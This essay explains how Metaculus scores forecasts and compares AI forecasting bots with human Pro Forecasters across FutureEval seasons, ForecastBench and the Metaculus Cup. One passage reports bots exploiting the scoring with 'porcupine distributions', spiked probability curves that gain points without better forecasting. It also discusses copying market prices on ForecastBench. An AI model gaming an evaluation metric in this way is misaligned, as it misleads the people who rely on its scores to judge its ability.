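Metaculus acknowledged when it introduced the new scores in 2023 that a forecaster with good judgement may score badly if they lack time and forget to update. It called this a big challenge for its aim of rewarding the people with the best judgement on important events. A prediction market avoids the problem, since someone who buys a share at 40 cents keeps the benefit of the low price without logging in again, but Metaculus thought markets had other drawbacks.

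Metaculus kept averaging because it wants to give readers accurate forecasts in real time, and averaging gives forecasters a reason to update. That is a good reason if the forecasts are the product, since the 24% that was right in January doesn't help a reader who looks up Alex's question in June. But a high score then reflects both judgement and free time, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

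Contests between people still normally use time-averaged scores. When Metaculus announced the Metaculus Cup, a series of four-month tournaments, it based the forecasting prizes on these scores and warned that questions would often close early. Metaculus also specified averaging in the rules of a 2025 contest it ran with RAND, a research organisation, and encouraged people to update their forecasts when information changed.

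### Joining late

Averaging also penalises people who find a question late. Someone who earns a steady peer score of +20 over the second half of a question gets +10 for the whole question. The first version of the peer leaderboard took a plain average across questions, so this could lower a forecaster's average even if they were forecasting as well as ever. If they already had an average of +20 on 40 questions, the new +10 would lower it to about +19.8, while skipping the question would have kept it at +20.

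Since 2024, Metaculus has divided by total coverage on the peer leaderboard, which removes this penalty. The late question adds 10 to the forecaster's total score and 0.5 to their total coverage, so their average is 810 divided by 40.5, which is still +20.

Metaculus deliberately penalizes joining a tournament late because it wants people to forecast early, but it also wants a tournament to be worth joining halfway through. Squaring the total score leaves someone who joins halfway with a quarter of the prize they would otherwise have won, while Sylvain calculated that a good forecaster who misses only the first 10% keeps 81%. The previous rule would have left them with 39% and 86%, respectively. Some alternatives that Metaculus rejected would have left someone who joined halfway with only 3%.

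### Scoring a single moment

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one chosen time, so forecasters don't need to keep updating their predictions. By default, this is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Spot scores use the same formulas as the ordinary baseline and peer scores. Coverage is 100% for anyone with a forecast standing at that time and 0% for everyone else.

A spot score also deals with early resolutions. If the question is still open at the chosen time, the forecast has the same weight whether the question resolves a week or a year later, so there is nothing to truncate. If Metaculus took the spot score before Alex's review, Alex's best forecast would be 24%, even if Alex never came back to the question.

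The spot score resembles a leaderboard that Metaculus considered as a defence against copying, based on the forecasts standing at the end of each question's hidden period. In 2023 Metaculus also suggested this leaderboard as a way to reward judgement without requiring updates. An alternative was to use the forecasts standing 10% of the way through each question's life, which would give people longer to find a question and think about it.

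Metaculus has a score for forecasts at the end of the hidden period, but no site-wide leaderboard for it. Its accuracy medals still use only time-averaged baseline and peer scores, and there is none for forecasts at the 10% mark. Scoring at the 10% mark would have made copying easier. On a question open for a year, that mark comes after about five weeks, long after the hidden period usually ends, so forecasters would have had a month to copy the crowd's forecast.

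Some contests score forecasts at a single moment. In the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which Metaculus runs with readers of Scott Alexander's blog, everyone's forecasts on 17 January decide the rankings and the division of $10,000. People can keep updating for the rest of the year, but later updates affect only their standing on the site's ordinary leaderboards. According to Metaculus (2026), its regular bot tournaments don't require updates either, but bots in its Market Pulse tournaments have to revise their forecasts continuously.

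## Scoring AI forecasters and questions about AI

The bot tournaments are Metaculus's main test of how AI systems compare with people. They began in the third quarter of 2024 as the AI Forecasting Benchmark, which Metaculus renamed FutureEval in February 2026. Developers enter programs that gather news about a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, most of which use the same short prompt with different models. In most seasons, ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus selects them for their forecasting record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

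### How the comparison works

In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus picked about a third of these, largely at random, for the Pros to answer too, which left 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus used spot scores, taken when the question closed. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast was therefore relying on information up to three days older than the bots'.

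Metaculus then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It chose the ten bots with the highest total peer scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have counted some of their luck as skill. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on a yes/no question and the average of their probability curves on a numerical one.

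The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two competitors. On each question it is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. Every shared question has a weight of 1. Metaculus gives some of the bot-only questions a different weight because their outcomes may be correlated, but ignoring those weights would have produced the same ten-bot team.

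On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, an average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, and −1.25 means about 99%. On numerical questions, where Metaculus apparently halves the logarithm, −20 would mean that the bots' probability curve was about two-thirds as high as the Pros' at the outcome.

### From a clear loss to a near tie

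Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added a sixth season to the series on 1 December 2026.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives. The Pros have led every time, but their leads in the two 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance. In spring the one-sided p-value was 0.247, so two equally good teams would produce a Pro lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The spring interval is also consistent with a real Pro lead of almost 5 points, so the near tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good.

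Metaculus also found that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the Pros would have won at least this many in only about one season in 200.

This is compatible with equal accuracy under the log score. Suppose the Pros forecast 97% and the bots forecast 95%. The Pros win by 2 points if the event happens and lose by 51 if it doesn't. A slightly more confident team will win most questions narrowly and lose a few heavily, and whether it scores higher overall depends on how often the unlikely outcomes occur.

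A single shared error can therefore decide a season. If the bot team gives 1% to something that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bots lose 230 points. Spread over 99 questions, that is 2.3 points a question, almost twice the spring gap. Taking the median protects the team from one bot's mistake, but not from a mistake that most of the bots make. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions hallucinations and out-of-date news as typical causes. The paper also found that 38% of the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 capped how extreme their forecasts could be, and that these tended to score higher than the other winners.

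### Teams and individuals

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually. Pros took nine of the top ten places on the 99 spring questions and six of the top ten in summer. These rankings make the bots look much worse than the team scores do.

Part of the difference comes from ranking by total score, because a bot misses out on points whenever it fails to submit a forecast. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average of +23.2 was higher than those of six of the ten Pros, but it finished fifteenth. Its interval ran from 11 to 35, so it may also have been lucky. Combining forecasts helped the bots too. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

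Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. "Bots" in these results therefore means a small group with a good record on other questions, and a typical entrant does much worse.

### What changed between seasons

In the early results, the bots' score against the Pros fell from −8.9 at the end of 2024 to −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but more than a third of that drop came from a change in question types. The two 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions, and Metaculus says the Pros' lead tends to be larger on other types. On yes/no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025.

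The improvement in 2026 needs a similar check, because easy questions also shrink the gap between two teams. If both teams give the right answer a probability between 97% and 99%, neither can win by more than about 2 points. The width of the intervals implies that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The two teams' forecasts had become much more alike, which may have been because the bots improved or because the answers were more obvious.

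The summer results suggest that easy questions were not the main explanation. If the questions had left little room for skill, the team of all 274 bots should have been close to the Pros too, but it was 12 points behind. The bots also improved on every question type between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Their scores rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes/no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions (of which there were only nine in spring) and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numerical questions.

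Bots could gain points on some numerical questions without forecasting any better. Some developers noticed that certain answers had to be whole numbers, so their bots submitted curves with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". A spike that doubles the curve's height at the outcome adds 35 points to the baseline score. People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their curves by hand on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it removes the advantage by converting the question to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

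Ordinary peer scores are even harder to compare between seasons than head-to-head scores. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged +18.9 against other bots, including dozens of Metaculus's own simple ones. The Community Prediction averages +14.8 on the main site, but against Metaculus users, so the higher score doesn't show that GreeneiBot2 is the better forecaster. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting bots, complains that the news, the questions and the other bots change from one season to the next, and that nobody can rerun last season with the old prompt.

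### The model leaderboard

Metaculus has a separate leaderboard for comparing models over time. It runs each major model with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and calculates a skill score from head-to-head scores between models. If model A beats model B by 10 points on the questions both answered, and B beats C by 5 on a different set, A should be about 15 points better than C, even if A and C have never answered the same question. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o is fixed at 0. Metaculus counts only forecasts from a model's first year, since models tend to get worse as their training data goes out of date.

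This accounts for differences in which questions were asked, provided that one model's advantage over another is fairly stable across questions. The score of a model that is good at elections and bad at economic statistics will still depend on the mix of questions.

Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first in mid-2026, with a score of 19.5. In May, Metaculus had put the best model about 16 points behind the Pros and extrapolated that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The bot team was only 1.25 points behind in spring because its ten members were elaborate programs, many of them combining several models and doing extensive research. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own bots made the top ten that season, and the best of them came eighteenth.

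### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete on the public site against anyone who enters. Metaculus's own bots placed 37th against 551 people in summer 2025 and 23rd against 539 that autumn. Specialised bots have since done much better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system from Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two people. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

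Small differences in rank mean little here. A Cup has about fifty questions, and laertes led the second-placed forecaster, a person, by 40 points. A forecaster who gives 75% on one question gains that much on a rival who gives 50%, if the question resolves Yes and both forecasts stand throughout. Five bots in the top ten is better evidence than one bot in first place, though these were interim standings.

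### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a separate benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

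Unlike Metaculus, ForecastBench uses the Brier score and has only yes/no questions. Half of them come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the Forecasting Research Institute generates the other half automatically from data such as share prices. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question because forecasters answer different sets of questions. On market questions, it estimates difficulty from how well the market did.

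The error that lost the bots 230 points in the example above (a forecast of 1% when the Pros gave 10%) would add only 0.17 to their Brier penalty on that question. A system that is usually excellent but occasionally badly wrong could therefore match the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still lose to the Pros on Metaculus.

A bigger weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so comparing them with 2026 systems relies on a statistical extrapolation. The Institute says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to ask the superforecasters for new forecasts in autumn 2026.

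Copying is also a problem here, because the systems in ForecastBench's main competition receive the current market price on market questions. *The copier line* calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given and that none demonstrably beat it, so a program that repeated the price would have outranked most of the field. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the calculation in *The copier line* doesn't depend on its opinion.

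Alexander (2026) concluded in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The FutureEval results support "equal" better than "beat", because the Pros were still slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons. These results come from live questions on which the bots couldn't copy their human competitors.

### The track record on AI questions

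All of FutureEval's questions resolve within months, but many of Metaculus's questions about AI take decades. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted 199 questions in the site's artificial intelligence category, with an average of 22.9 years between publication and scheduled close. Only 50 had resolved. Across all of Metaculus, just eight questions had a forecast from five years before resolution that could be checked.

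The analysis also reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI and called this close to random, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus (2023) replied in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which included several related categories and found a Brier score of 0.207 across 64 resolved yes/no questions.

Metaculus argued that this was far better than chance. A forecast of 29% gets an average Brier score of 0.206 when the true probability is 29%, so a score near 0.2 can mean that the questions were uncertain. In a simulation where the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But chance, meaning a forecast of 50% on every question, is an easy standard to beat because most of these questions resolve No. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* calculated that always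 forecasting the average outcome, 36.5%, would have scored 0.232 in its sample. The Community Prediction did better than that in Metaculus's sample and slightly worse in the narrower one.

The evidence was stronger for the 88 questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the answer be below x?". Lower scores are better. Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the outcome. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. Metaculus calculated that luck alone would produce such an advantage less than 0.1% of the time.

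The log score gave a less favorable result on a different set of questions. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus's forecasts of AI progress had an average log score, where higher is better, of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved numerical questions. Some of that difference may come from how people wrote the questions, because doubling the width of a question's range without changing anyone's forecast adds 0.69 to every log score.

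These reviews all predate the baseline and peer scores, and they cover only questions that had resolved. Questions with a deadline usually can't resolve as No before the deadline, so an early tally favours people who expect fast progress.

### Scoring a forecast of general AI

In its 2023 review, Metaculus mentioned a question about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Forecasters draw a probability curve over the possible dates and get no score until the question resolves. Someone who expected general AI in the 2040s and now expects it by 2030 can't yet find out from Metaculus whether either forecast was good.

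Truncation shrinks scores when a question resolves early. Suppose a question like this is due to stay open for 20 years, and general AI arrives after seven. A forecaster whose curve was worth +100 throughout gets +35, because the remaining 13 years count as zero. Another whose curve was worth +60 gets +21, so the gap between them falls from 40 points to 14. The medal rules would count these points towards the period when the question was due to close, 13 years later.

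The reward for keeping the forecast up to date is even smaller. Research that improves a forecast by 20 points for one year of a 20-year question adds 1 point to the final score, while the same improvement for the whole of a four-month question adds 20. A forecaster who cares about the leaderboard therefore gains more by spending the time on the four-month question.

Short-term questions about AI do provide quick feedback. FutureEval's spring questions, for example, included whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. It is harder to know how well success on such questions predicts success at forecasting the arrival of general AI. Metaculus wrote in 2023 that forecasters probably need to understand factors such as access to hardware to get the long-range questions right, but that understanding them might not be enough.
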